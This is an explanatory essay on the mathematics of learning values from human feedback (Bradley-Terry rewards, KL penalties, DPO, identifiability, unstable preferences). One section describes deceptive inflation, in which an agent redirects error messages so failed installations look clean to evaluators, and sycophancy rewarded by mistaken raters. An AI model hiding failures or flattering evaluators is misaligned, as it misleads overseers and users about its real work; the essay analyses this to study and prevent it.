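# What value learning from human feedback converges to, and which constraints shape it

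## What is learned from human feedback, and what would it mean to converge?

Value learning is the attempt to give an AI system its goals by inferring them from human behaviour or judgment, instead of writing them down. Its best-known form for language models, the systems behind chat assistants, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use many such picks to fit a function that scores answers, then train the model to write answers that score highly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason for this approach, which is that people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can define it.

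Given plentiful human choices and thorough training, the procedure's result depends on the statistical model behind the scores, how far developers let the language model move from its starting point, and how the fitting process combines the choices of people who disagree.

### Origins and present use

The statistical half of the method is much older than language models. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952, and Halpern and colleagues trace its central equation to earlier work by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. The Elo ratings of chess players use the same model. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought human comparisons into modern machine learning with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and in 2020 Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied the idea to language models that write summaries. RLHF then became the standard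 way to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate scoring function.

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two others alongside RLHF, which are rewards that a program can verify, mostly in mathematics and coding, and rewards from a language model that grades answers against a written rubric. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, lists both RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the judgments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, describes the aim of post-training as behaviour in line with Claude's constitution, the company's written statement of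 the model's values, and still includes "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also includes preference data used during reinforcement learning. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek has moved further from the original RLHF method. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its developers use rules and test cases where answers are easy to check. For everything else, they have replaced the conventional reward model with the language model itself, which grades answers against rubrics, using only a small set of human annotations. The mathematics of comparisons therefore covers part of current training. It applies unchanged when an AI judge picks between two answers, but the preferences are then the judge's.

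### From comparisons to rewards

For a fixed prompt (the text the model responds to), the win rate P_ij is the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers response i to response j. Without ties, P_ij + P_ji = 1.

A win rate of 0.6 for option i could mean that each person would choose i six times in ten, or that six people in ten always choose i and the other four never do. If each person judges a pair only once, the records look the same in both cases. Standard practice, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, adopts the first reading, treating annotators as interchangeable and conflicting picks as noise around a shared truth.

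A reward model is a function r that gives each response one number. In practice it is usually a neural network, often a copy of the language model that developers are about to train, so that it can also score responses nobody has compared. To connect its numbers to people's picks, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model:

P_ij = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a win rate of 0.73, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a win rate of 0.95. Win rates depend only on differences in reward, so adding ten to every reward leaves them unchanged. For one person with utilities u_i, the formula becomes σ(β(u_i − u_j)), where β is the person's choice sharpness, or how strongly their choices follow their utilities. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always pick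 what they value more.

Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded picks most probable. Each pick of response w over response l adds log σ(r_w − r_l) to the log-likelihood. The slope of this term with respect to r_w is 1 − σ(r_w − r_l), so a pick that is already very probable under the current rewards barely changes them, while an improbable one changes them much more.

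How often each response comes up for comparison also matters. Call this the sampling distribution, μ, and suppose that both members of each pair come from it independently. As the picks multiply, the average log-likelihood tends to

2 Σ_i Σ_j μ_i μ_j P_ij log σ(r_i − r_j),

where P_ii, a response against itself, counts as 1/2. The factor 2 is there because either member of a pair can come up first. People enter this expression only through their win rates. The developers enter it too, through μ, since they decide which responses to put in front of people.

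### Five people and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small example. Five people state their colour preferences, and a language model has to name one colour. Ana and Bob rank red over green over blue. Carla, Dario and Eve rank blue over red over green. Each person's ranking is fixed, so the win rate of one colour over another is the share of the five who prefer it.

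If each pair of colours comes up equally often, maximising the log-likelihood with blue's reward set to zero gives red a reward of about 0.305 and green about −1.24. The table compares the actual win rates with those the fitted rewards imply.

| Comparison | People who agree | Actual win rate | Win rate implied by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| Blue over red | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
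| Blue over green | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.78 |

No set of rewards could match all the win rates in the middle column. A win rate of 0.6 corresponds to a reward lead of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.405. Blue would need that lead over both red and green, which would give red and green equal rewards, but all five people prefer red to green. The best fit is therefore a compromise. Its average loss (the negative log-likelihood per comparison) is 0.560, compared with 0.693 for predicting 0.5 for every pair and 0.449 for predicting each pair separately from its known win rate.

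The compromise ranks red first, although three of the five people prefer blue to either alternative. This happens because of how the fitting rule handles disagreement, so more data from these five people would not change it.

### From rewards to a policy

For any given prompt, the trained language model defines a probability distribution over responses, usually called the policy, π. Training starts from a reference model, π_ref, typically one that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. In each round of training, the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

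Developers usually add a brake, because the reward model is only an estimate. The brake is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_i π_i log(π_i / π_ref,i).

If a reference model gives each of two possible answers probability 0.5, a policy that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, which is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. At 1 and 0, the divergence is 0.69. It is much larger when the policy favours an answer that the reference model rarely gives. Raising an answer from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, for example, gives a divergence of about 4.5. The policy cannot give any probability to an answer that has none under the reference model, because the divergence would then be infinite.

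The full objective weighs average reward against this cost:

maximise Σ_i π_i r_i − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The penalty weight τ is the amount of reward deducted per unit of divergence from the reference model. In the colour example, suppose the reference model names each colour a third of the time. A policy that matches it earns an average reward of −0.312 and incurs no penalty. A policy that always answers red earns 0.305 and has a divergence of log 3, about 1.10. After the penalty, the all-red policy scores 0.195 with τ = 0.1, clearly better than matching the reference model, but −0.79 with τ = 1, which is clearly worse. For any τ above zero, some intermediate policy scores higher than both.

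### Four senses of convergence

"RLHF converges" can mean four different things, depending on what grows or shrinks and on what stays fixed in the meantime.

In the statistical sense, convergence means that the estimated rewards approach a limit as comparisons accumulate, with the population and the sampling distribution held constant. Maura-Rivero and colleagues built their datasets by drawing two colours at random, then a person at random, and recording that person's choice, 2,048 times. With three colours, each pair gets roughly 680 comparisons, so a win rate of 0.6 can be estimated with a standard error of about 0.02. Four times the data would halve that error. Unlimited data would eliminate the sampling noise but would not reduce the misfit shown in the table above.

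A finite limit may not exist. If people only compared red with green, red would win every time, a larger gap between their scores would always fit the data better, and the estimated gap would grow for as long as the fitting continued. Blue prevents this in the example because it sometimes beats red and sometimes loses to green. The scores of real reward models must also generalize to responses, prompts and people outside the sample, as Halpern and colleagues stress, and more comparisons of the same pairs cannot ensure that they do. Questions about the data limit include what unlimited feedback from one person reveals, whose preferences prevail when people disagree, and what follows for fairness and average welfare.

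Convergence can also mean what happens with more optimisation when the reward model and the penalty weight are fixed. The policy then approaches whichever distribution maximises the objective, so training can converge perfectly on the best policy for a bad reward. The question of which behaviour training settles on once the reward is fixed concerns this sense of convergence. The same question arises for methods that fit no single reward, but with a different objective.

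Weakening the penalty means comparing the endpoints of many training runs, each with a smaller τ than the last. As τ goes to zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, provided that no other response ties with it and the reference model gives it some probability. This is different from training for longer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues write that the penalty becomes negligible either through a small weight or through training "for long enough", but with a fixed positive τ, longer training only brings the policy closer to the penalised optimum. The second route does work when τ is zero and only early stopping keeps the policy near its start, and the initial penalty coefficient in their own RLHF experiments was zero. Whether closeness to the starting model protects against a wrong reward depends on the limit as τ goes to zero. The effect of explicit constraints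 on harm, length or group welfare also depends partly on it, because those constraints may still bind after the penalty has faded.

When developers repeat the whole procedure, the trained policy writes new responses, people compare them, and developers use the comparisons to train a new reward model and then a new policy. Convergence over repeated rounds means reaching a fixed point, a policy that another round would leave unchanged. There is no guarantee that a fixed point exists, that there is only one, or that repeated training finds it. The sampling distribution can also change from round to round, because the policy now determines which responses people see. If the model answers red almost every time, nearly all new comparisons are between red and red and carry no information about blue.

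The order in which one takes the limits can also change the result. Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran a second population in which a third of people rank red over green over blue, a third green over blue over red, and a third blue over red over green. By symmetry, unlimited data would give all three colours the same reward, so the best policy under any positive penalty would be the reference model. Their run used a finite sample and no initial penalty, and the policy ended up naming green with probability one. They attribute such outcomes to the randomness of training, which leaves one colour with a slightly higher reward. On their account, another run could just as well have settled on red or blue.

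## What does unlimited feedback from one person reveal about what they value?

Carla, one of the five people in the colour example, ranks blue over red over green. Suppose she is the only annotator and answers as many comparisons as developers want to ask. This removes both disagreement between people and sampling error. Developers must still infer her values from her choices, which requires an assumption about how she chooses.

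### Utility gaps and choice sharpness

The most favourable assumption is that Carla really is a Bradley-Terry chooser, with utilities u_i and choice sharpness β. Repeating a pair without end gives her exact win rate, and the formula, run backwards, turns it into a gap:

log(P_ij / P_ji) = β(u_i − u_j).

If she picks blue over red 73.1 per cent of the time, the left-hand side is 1, and a reward model will put blue 1 above red. Her utility gap could be 1 with β = 1, 10 with β = 0.1 (she cares a lot but chooses carelessly), or 0.1 with β = 10 (she hardly cares but chooses very precisely). Further comparisons cannot separate these cases, because her choice probabilities depend only on the gap multiplied by β. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that scaling a reward has the same effect as changing the noise in people's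 choices, and mostly leave out the noise parameter for that reason.

The feedback still determines the ratios between gaps in value, provided β is the same for every pair. If Carla also picks red over green 73.1 per cent of the time, blue is as far above red as red is above green, and the model predicts that she will pick blue over green 88.1 per cent of the time (σ(2)). If she picked blue over green at a different rate, say 95 per cent, she would not be a Bradley-Terry chooser with a single β.

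The missing unit is harmless if developers only want to know her favourite colour. It matters when they weigh the reward against something else. For example, doubling every reward has the same effect on the best penalised policy as halving the penalty weight τ. The unit also matters when developers average over several people, whose units may differ.

### Choices without noise

In the original example, Carla's choices reveal only her ranking of the options. She picks blue over red every time, and would do so whether her utilities for blue, red and green were 10, 9 and 0 or 10, 1 and 0.

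The Bradley-Terry fit still has to produce numbers, and the best-fitting gap is infinite, as it would be if the five people only compared red with green. The loss on each pick is log(1 + e^(−g)) for a gap of g, which is 0.69 at g = 0, 0.0067 at g = 5 and 0.000045 at g = 10. The gap grows ever more slowly, though. If it moves at a rate equal to the slope of the log-likelihood, 1 − σ(g), it is about 4.6 after 100 units of training time and about 9.2 after 10,000. The number in the finished reward model therefore depends mainly on when developers stopped fitting, or on any extra term they added to keep rewards small. (DPO and IPO respond to such gaps in different ways, which affects the policies they produce.)

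If Carla is occasionally inattentive, the fitted gap is finite, but its size reflects how carefully she clicks, not how strongly she prefers blue. If 2 per cent of her picks are coin flips, blue wins 99 per cent of the time and the fitted gap is log 99, about 4.6. If only 0.2 per cent are coin flips, the gap is about 6.9, even though her utilities are the same.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove that noisy comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model carry strictly more information about a reward than perfect ones. Under that model, people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so the frequency of mistakes gives the size of the gap. They take β, the parameter that sets the noise level, as given, and they warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the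 noise. For example, a win rate of 99.9 per cent implies a gap 6.9 times as large as a win rate of 73.1 per cent does under Bradley-Terry, but 5.0 times as large if the noise follows a normal distribution.

Carla's ranking is enough for a system that can simply answer blue, but not for one that must choose between uncertain outcomes. Suppose the choice is between red for certain and a coin toss between blue and green. If her utilities for blue, red and green are 10, 9 and 0, red is worth 9 and the coin toss 5, so red is better. If they are 10, 1 and 0, red is worth only 1 and the coin toss is better. The standard solution in economics, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern, is to ask her about gambles. If Carla is indifferent between red for certain and a lottery that gives blue with probability 0.9 and green otherwise, red's utility is nine-tenths of the way from green's to blue's. Skalse and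 colleagues confirm that, for single outcomes like these colours, preferences over lotteries determine everything about the utilities except the zero and unit of the scale. Ordinary RLHF, however, asks people to compare two answers, and seldom two lotteries over answers.

### Rewards that fit the same data

Skalse and colleagues build these observations into a general test. They treat a source of data as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data it would produce in unlimited quantity. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ with f(R₁) = f(R₂) fit the data equally well, so a learner could end up with either. They then treat the intended use as a second function, g, for example the one that returns the best policy for a reward. The ambiguity does no harm exactly when

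f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

When Carla answers without noise, f returns her ranking of the colours. The utilities (10, 9, 0) and (10, 1, 0) give the same ranking. They pass the test if g returns her favourite colour, which is the same under both, but fail it if g returns her choice between red and the coin toss, which differs.

The framework is useful when people compare trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, such as the steps of a software agent. Each step has its own reward, but a person who compares whole trajectories reacts to the total, and many sets of step rewards give the same totals. For instance, adding 5 points for reaching a halfway stage and subtracting 5 for leaving it would not change any comparison of complete runs. Reinforcement learning researchers call this potential shaping, and it leaves the best policy unchanged. According to Skalse and colleagues,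 most of the ambiguity in common data sources is harmless in this way if developers want an optimal policy for the same environment. Noiseless comparisons are the notable exception, for the reason the coin toss illustrates.

A change of environment is more serious. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. A reward of 10 for X and 0 for Y averages 5, as does a reward of 0 for X and 10 for Y, so an expert demonstrating the task would behave identically under both. If X occurs nine times in ten after deployment, the action is worth 9 under the first reward and 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from this type of data can take essentially any average value wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one. Comparisons of actual trajectories provide more information, because the evaluator sees whether X or Y happened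 and can judge that outcome. They still contain no information about steps that could never occur in training, and an agent with a new tool can take many such steps.

### Do people judge by reward or by regret?

These results assume that people compare trajectories by adding up rewards. Knox and colleagues think this describes people poorly. They imagine a task in which an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal, and two clips of two steps each. The agent walks towards the goal in one clip and away from it in the other. Both clips sum to −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will be indifferent, but most people would surely prefer the clip in which the agent gets closer.

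Their alternative is regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain outcomes, it is

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the most an agent can still earn from a given position. Let the agent start five steps from the goal, so that V(start) = −5. Walking two steps towards the goal leaves V(end) = −3, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Walking two steps away leaves V(end) = −7 and a regret of 4. If choices follow differences in regret with β = 1, the clip towards the goal wins with probability σ(4), about 98 per cent.

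Suppose people do choose this way and developers fit summed rewards anyway. They can find step rewards whose totals reproduce the regrets: 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, where the true reward is −1 for both. An agent that maximises these learned rewards still walks to the goal. But both clips have the same length, so adding a constant to every step changes no comparison, and 3 for a step towards the goal and 1 for a step away fit equally well. With those rewards, every step adds to the agent's total, so it does best by wandering forever without reaching the goal.

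The free constant causes trouble even for people who do add up rewards. Knox and colleagues prove that the summed-reward model can fail to identify the right behaviour when trajectories in a task can differ in length. They prove the same for noiseless choices and for single-step clips. Skalse and colleagues reach a more favourable result because they allow comparisons between fragments of any length, including an empty one, which determines the constant. Knox and colleagues also show that, given unlimited choices that follow regret, the regret model recovers a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. In human comparisons they collected in a grid world, a simple game on a square board, the regret model predicted people's choices better than the summed-reward model and led to better policies.

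Judging by regret is harder for the evaluator, who has to recognise good play on sight. That is reasonable to expect on a small board, but much less so for a long mathematical proof. Regret also favours good decisions over lucky ones, so someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high reward but also a high regret. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either standard, depending on how the question is presented in the interface.

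The dispute matters less for ordinary chat data. The two models agree when two trajectories start from the same place, have no randomness in their transitions and run to the end. Two finished answers to one prompt meet these conditions, but a single turn mid-conversation or an hour of an agent's unfinished work does not.

### When the model of the chooser is wrong

Regret and summed reward are only two candidate models of how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that every usable model will be somewhat wrong, since a complete one would answer many of the main questions of psychology. They study inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour instead of comparisons, but the same difficulty applies to both. Standard models in inverse reinforcement learning assume that people discount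 the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, but behavioural research suggests that both assumptions are false.

In earlier work that Skalse and Abate review, Chan and colleagues (2021) found in experiments that a wrong model of the person can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves. Freedman and colleagues (2020) found that mistakes about which options a person had sometimes lead to catastrophic results. For example, if Carla picks red because blue was not on offer, a learner that thinks blue was available will conclude that she likes red best.

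Learning the model of the chooser from the same data does not solve the problem. If blue wins 73.1 per cent of the time, the data fit a model in which Carla values blue more by 1 and has β = 1. They fit equally well if she values red more by 1 and has β = −1, meaning she tends to pick what she likes less. The second explanation is absurd only because of what everyone already believes about people. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved impossibility results for this kind of joint learning, and as Skalse and Abate explain, a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the bad solutions. Biases confined to particular contexts raise the same problem. If Carla's choices go wrong only when the question is about politics, her data look exactly like those of someone with unusual political tastes. Developers would need outside evidence, such as a check against known answers, to tell the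 two apart.

Language adds another difficulty because almost any message has near-copies. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) uses the messages "dog", "cat" and "feline". Suppose someone is equally likely to choose "dog" or "cat". If "feline" is added, the probabilities should become 1/2 for "dog" and 1/4 each for "cat" and "feline". The reward models in RLHF assume independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), meaning a third option never changes the odds between the first two. A model fitted to these three-way choices gives "dog" a reward log 2 (about 0.69) higher than "cat". It therefore predicts that "dog" will be chosen over "cat" two-thirds of the time, although the true rate is half. The error comes entirely from the number of paraphrases offered for each answer, and the paper warns that it can create perverse incentives to generate undesirable messages.

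### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Even a person whose choices fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly can judge only what she sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies a person who sees an observation, such as a log file, forms a belief about what really happened, and chooses according to the expected value under that belief. If what happened fully determines the observation, standard RLHF with unlimited data recovers that expected value exactly, so the policy learns to maximise how good its work looks to her.

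This can go wrong in two ways, both defined relative to a truly optimal policy. In *deceptive inflation*, the trained policy looks better than the optimal one, and the evaluator overestimates its work by more on average. In *overjustification*, the evaluator underestimates the trained policy's work by less, but the policy actually performs worse because it spends effort making a good impression.

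Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an agent that has to install a software package and can redirect error messages away from the log. For illustration, suppose the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 10, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −7 because nobody will know to repair it, and skipping the installation 0. Success prints a message whether or not the agent redirects errors, but a hidden failure and a skipped installation both leave the log empty. When the evaluator sees an empty log, they believe with probability p that the agent has hidden a failure.

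| What the agent does | True average value | Apparent value, p = 0.2 | Apparent value, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1.4 | −6.3 |
| Installs with normal logging | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 1.5 | 4.3 | 1.85 |

Normal logging is the best policy, but a trusting evaluator with p = 0.2 will rate hiding errors highest and overestimate its value by 2.8 on average. The evaluator's top-rated policy changes only when p rises above 5/7, about 0.71. Lang and colleagues computed the threshold in advance for their own version of this example, and the trained agents switched policies at the predicted point.

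Too much suspicion causes the opposite failure. In another example, a successful installation prints nothing unless the agent asks for a long log, which the person would prefer not to read. An evaluator who assumes that no output means the agent did nothing will teach it to print the log every time.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not look best, then the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. A policy's apparent value equals its true value plus average overestimation minus average underestimation. The trained policy has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the optimal policy, so either its average overestimation must be higher (deceptive inflation) or its average underestimation must be lower (overjustification). They add that the result applies to DPO.

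If developers knew exactly what the evaluator believes about the things she cannot see, they could account for those beliefs when fitting rewards to her feedback. Lang and colleagues work out what her feedback would still leave undetermined. A change to the rewards does not affect her choices if it averages to zero under her beliefs for every observation she might make. For example, successful installations with and without error hiding produce the same log, so her feedback determines only their average value. In the logging example, however, no such ambiguity remains. Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four small simulations where the standard method had failed, and it found the best policy in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because their theory had predicted that the data would be ambiguous. These tests used a simulated evaluator whose beliefs were known,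 and no real project has that knowledge.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with people even when they are wrong, fits the same analysis. Suppose an evaluator wants the truth, values a correct answer at 1 and a wrong one at 0, and is 80 per cent sure of something false. To her, an answer that agrees with her looks worth 0.8 and one that corrects her looks worth 0.2. With β = 3, she picks the agreeable answer with probability σ(1.8), about 86 per cent. Asking her a million more times would measure that probability very precisely, but her feedback would still reward the mistake. This meets the formal definitions of both deceptive inflation and overjustification, because the agreeable policy raises her overestimates and removes her underestimates while giving worse answers.

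An honest error by the evaluator is enough to produce the effect in this example, without any vanity. If people also enjoy agreement for its own sake, the effect will be stronger, and we can't tell from comparisons alone how much each cause contributes. Lang and colleagues cite two experimental papers from 2024, by Wen and colleagues and by Denison and colleagues, as detailed evidence that deceptive behaviour emerges in practice when evaluators have limited time or see only part of the work. Both papers predate current models by two years, so they are better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how common it is now.

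### Preferences that form during the question

Everything so far assumes that Carla has a value for each response before anyone asks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt this holds for many of the judgments that matter most. They draw on survey research, including Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question again months later. Such answers are called non-attitudes. Other answers are constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

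In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a polite greeting, three times, as 10, 50 and 100. In a second dataset, one person rated a request for help sabotaging a reactor's safety systems 100 out of 100 for harm and a reworded version 0. Across three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, 16.7 per cent of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

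It is much less clear how common this is. Ghafouri and colleagues report that 136 of 683 comparable pairs in PRISM, about 20 per cent, differ by at least 15 points. Only 65 of those 136 involve identical answers, and only 44 of the 65 also come from the same chatbot, so many of the gaps may reflect differences between the answers. They class 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, partly because they judge that nobody could plausibly have a preference about such content, which means a greeting is classed this way almost by definition.

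In the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harm. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the more inconsistent raters flips the majority label, harmful or not, for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Their appendix explains that they repeatedly drew five raters, took a majority vote on whether the prompt scored above 50, and compared the result for all raters with the results for the more consistent half and the less consistent half. The label flipped for 17 prompts (11.3 per cent) with the more consistent half and for 11 (7.3 per cent) with the less consistent half, which adds up to 18.6 per cent. The headline figure seems to combine these two separate comparisons, and removing the inconsistent raters seems to flip only about one label in nine.

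Even one in nine is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues aimed for 64 per cent of their prompts to fall in the middle three of eleven harm levels, and labels on such borderline cases flip easily. A random half of the raters would probably flip some labels too, but Ghafouri and colleagues did not include such a pool.

A deeper problem is that the measure of inconsistency does not use repeated ratings. For each rater, it divides the spread of scores across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, by the spread across randomly chosen prompts. A ratio near 1 is supposed to indicate weak or absent preferences. But prompts on one theme range from mild to severe by design, so someone who carefully scores each prompt by its severity, whatever the theme, will have a ratio of about 1. A rater who gives every privacy prompt 20 and every prompt about children 90 will have a ratio of 0 and count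 as perfectly consistent. The finding that "consistent" raters give harm scores 13 points higher on average may therefore reflect two styles of judging more than a difference between real and unreal preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering on their measure would improve a reward model.

Their evidence establishes that some people give very different answers to the same or nearly the same question. They accept that this can be compatible with a Bradley-Terry reading, in which someone who picks A over B in 75 per cent of contexts may simply have a weak preference for A. They also grant that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes easier than rating an abstract quality, and both of their datasets consist of ratings.

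A preference is harder to learn when it depends on how the question is worded. Suppose Carla picks blue over red 90 per cent of the time under one phrasing and 40 per cent under another. If developers use each phrasing half the time, unlimited data give blue a win rate of 65 per cent and a reward gap of 0.62 in its favour. If they use the first phrasing nine times in ten, the gap is 1.73. If they use it one time in ten, the gap is −0.20, and the reward model scores red higher. The estimate converges in every case, but its limit depends on how often the developers use each phrasing.

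Repeating some questions and rewording others would reveal this kind of instability. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that a basic version of these checks would add 5 to 10 per cent to the cost of annotation. But a person who always reads "helpful" as "comforting" will pass any test of consistency. Researchers would need to interview her, or compare groups of raters, to find out that she was answering a different question.

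## Which behaviour does training settle on once the reward is fixed?

Suppose developers have finished fitting the rewards, which in the colour example are 0.305 for red, 0 for blue and −1.24 for green. These numbers may be wrong, but they stay fixed from here on. Whether the penalty protects against such errors is a separate question. With the rewards fixed, the policy that maximises average reward minus the penalty has an exact formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derive in a few lines in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

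### The best policy under a KL penalty

The quantity to maximise is

Σ_i π_i r_i − τ Σ_i π_i log(π_i / π_ref,i).

Because r_i equals τ log exp(r_i/τ), both terms fit under one logarithm:

−τ Σ_i π_i log( π_i / (π_ref,i exp(r_i/τ)) ).

The denominators do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each by their sum, Z = Σ_i π_ref,i exp(r_i/τ), turns them into a proper distribution:

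π*_i = π_ref,i exp(r_i/τ) / Z.

The objective then becomes

τ log Z − τ KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on the policy, so only the KL divergence is left to minimise. It is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*, and its score is τ log Z.

With a reference model that names each colour a third of the time, the formula gives the following probabilities.

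| Penalty weight τ | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35.4% | 34.3% | 30.3% |
| 1 | 51.3% | 37.8% | 10.9% |
| 0.1 | 95.5% | 4.5% | 0.00002% |

At τ = 1, the best policy scores −0.126, which is better than copying the reference model or always answering red. At τ = 0.1, the best policy scores 0.1998, slightly above the all-red policy's 0.195.

For any two responses, Z cancels and the formula becomes a statement about odds:

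π*_i / π*_j = (π_ref,i / π_ref,j) × exp((r_i − r_j)/τ).

The policy's odds between two responses are the reference model's odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward gap. As τ grows, this factor approaches 1 and the policy approaches the reference model. As τ approaches zero, the factor grows without limit, so the top-scoring response takes all the probability. Responses tied for the top score share that probability in the same proportions as under the reference model.

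Training can turn a small majority among annotators into a large one in the model's answers. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, imagine a question on which 51 per cent of annotators prefer one answer and 49 per cent the other. An accurate reward model scores the majority answer only 0.04 higher. Let τ be the weight of the penalty for departing from the reference model. If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, the best policy picks the majority answer 51 per cent of the time at τ = 1, 60 per cent at τ = 0.1 and 98 per cent at τ = 0.01. Without any penalty, it picks that answer every time.

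All this assumes that the network can represent the best policy and that training finds it, but a real run may stop well short of that policy. Developers also cannot skip training and evaluate the formula instead, because for a language model Z is a sum over every text the model could write.

### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues avoid computing Z by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a given policy would be optimal:

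r_i = τ log(π_i / π_ref,i) + τ log Z.

The Bradley-Terry model only uses differences between rewards, and τ log Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels. Substituting the rest into the model gives

P_ij = σ( τ log(π_i / π_ref,i) − τ log(π_j / π_ref,j) ).

Developers can now fit the policy to the comparisons directly. Each pick of response w over response l contributes a loss of

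−log σ( τ log(π_w / π_ref,w) − τ log(π_l / π_ref,l) ).

This is the loss for fitting a reward model, with τ log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward. Training raises the probability of w relative to l, most strongly where this term is currently higher for l than for w. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model's text to degenerate. DPO needs no sampling from the model during training.

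They also prove that, under mild conditions, this substitution loses no generality, because every set of rewards corresponds to a policy, and adding a constant to all the rewards does not change that policy. RLHF and DPO therefore have the same optimum if the comparisons cover all the responses, the policy can take any form and training reaches the minimum of the loss. In the colour example, DPO with τ = 1 reaches the same compromise as RLHF (51, 38 and 11 per cent), even though the five people do not follow the Bradley-Terry model.

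### Where the equivalence breaks

Suppose a model can answer red, blue or green, but people only ever compare red with blue, and they prefer blue 60 per cent of the time. At τ = 1 with a uniform reference model, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy's probabilities for red and blue are in the ratio 2 to 3. A policy of 40 per cent red, 60 per cent blue and almost no green meets this condition, and so does one of 4 per cent red, 6 per cent blue and 90 per cent green. The second policy has a KL divergence of 0.71 from the reference model. A KL penalty computed on the model's own answers would be different for the two policies, but the DPO loss is the same.

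A reward model has no data on green either, but it still gives green a score by generalizing from the other colours. Reinforcement learning then uses that score whenever the policy answers green. In DPO, green's probability depends on how the network's shared parameters change as it learns about red and blue. Training can shift probability to answers nobody intended, which Razin and colleagues (2025) call likelihood displacement.

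Rare comparisons cause a milder version of the problem. If the starting model answers blue 98 per cent of the time and red and green 1 per cent each, and both answers in each pair come from that model, 10,000 pairs will include about 196 of red with blue and only two of red with green. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses how many comparisons training needs, assuming Bradley-Terry choosers and a simple family of policies. It uses a number C to measure how poorly the starting model covers the answers that matter under the best policy. C can grow exponentially with the distance between the starting model and the best policy. To reduce the error to ε, a method that only has comparisons of the starting model's answers needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case, while DPO with a fresh batch of comparisons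 from the updated policy in each round needs about C log(1/ε). For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 10,000C comparisons for the first method and 4.6C for the second.

This lower bound applies to any method that learns from such a fixed dataset, including one that fits a reward model first, so it is not a reason to prefer classic RLHF over DPO. It supports collecting new comparisons during training, although this has its own long-run risks when each new round of comparisons uses the model's own outputs.

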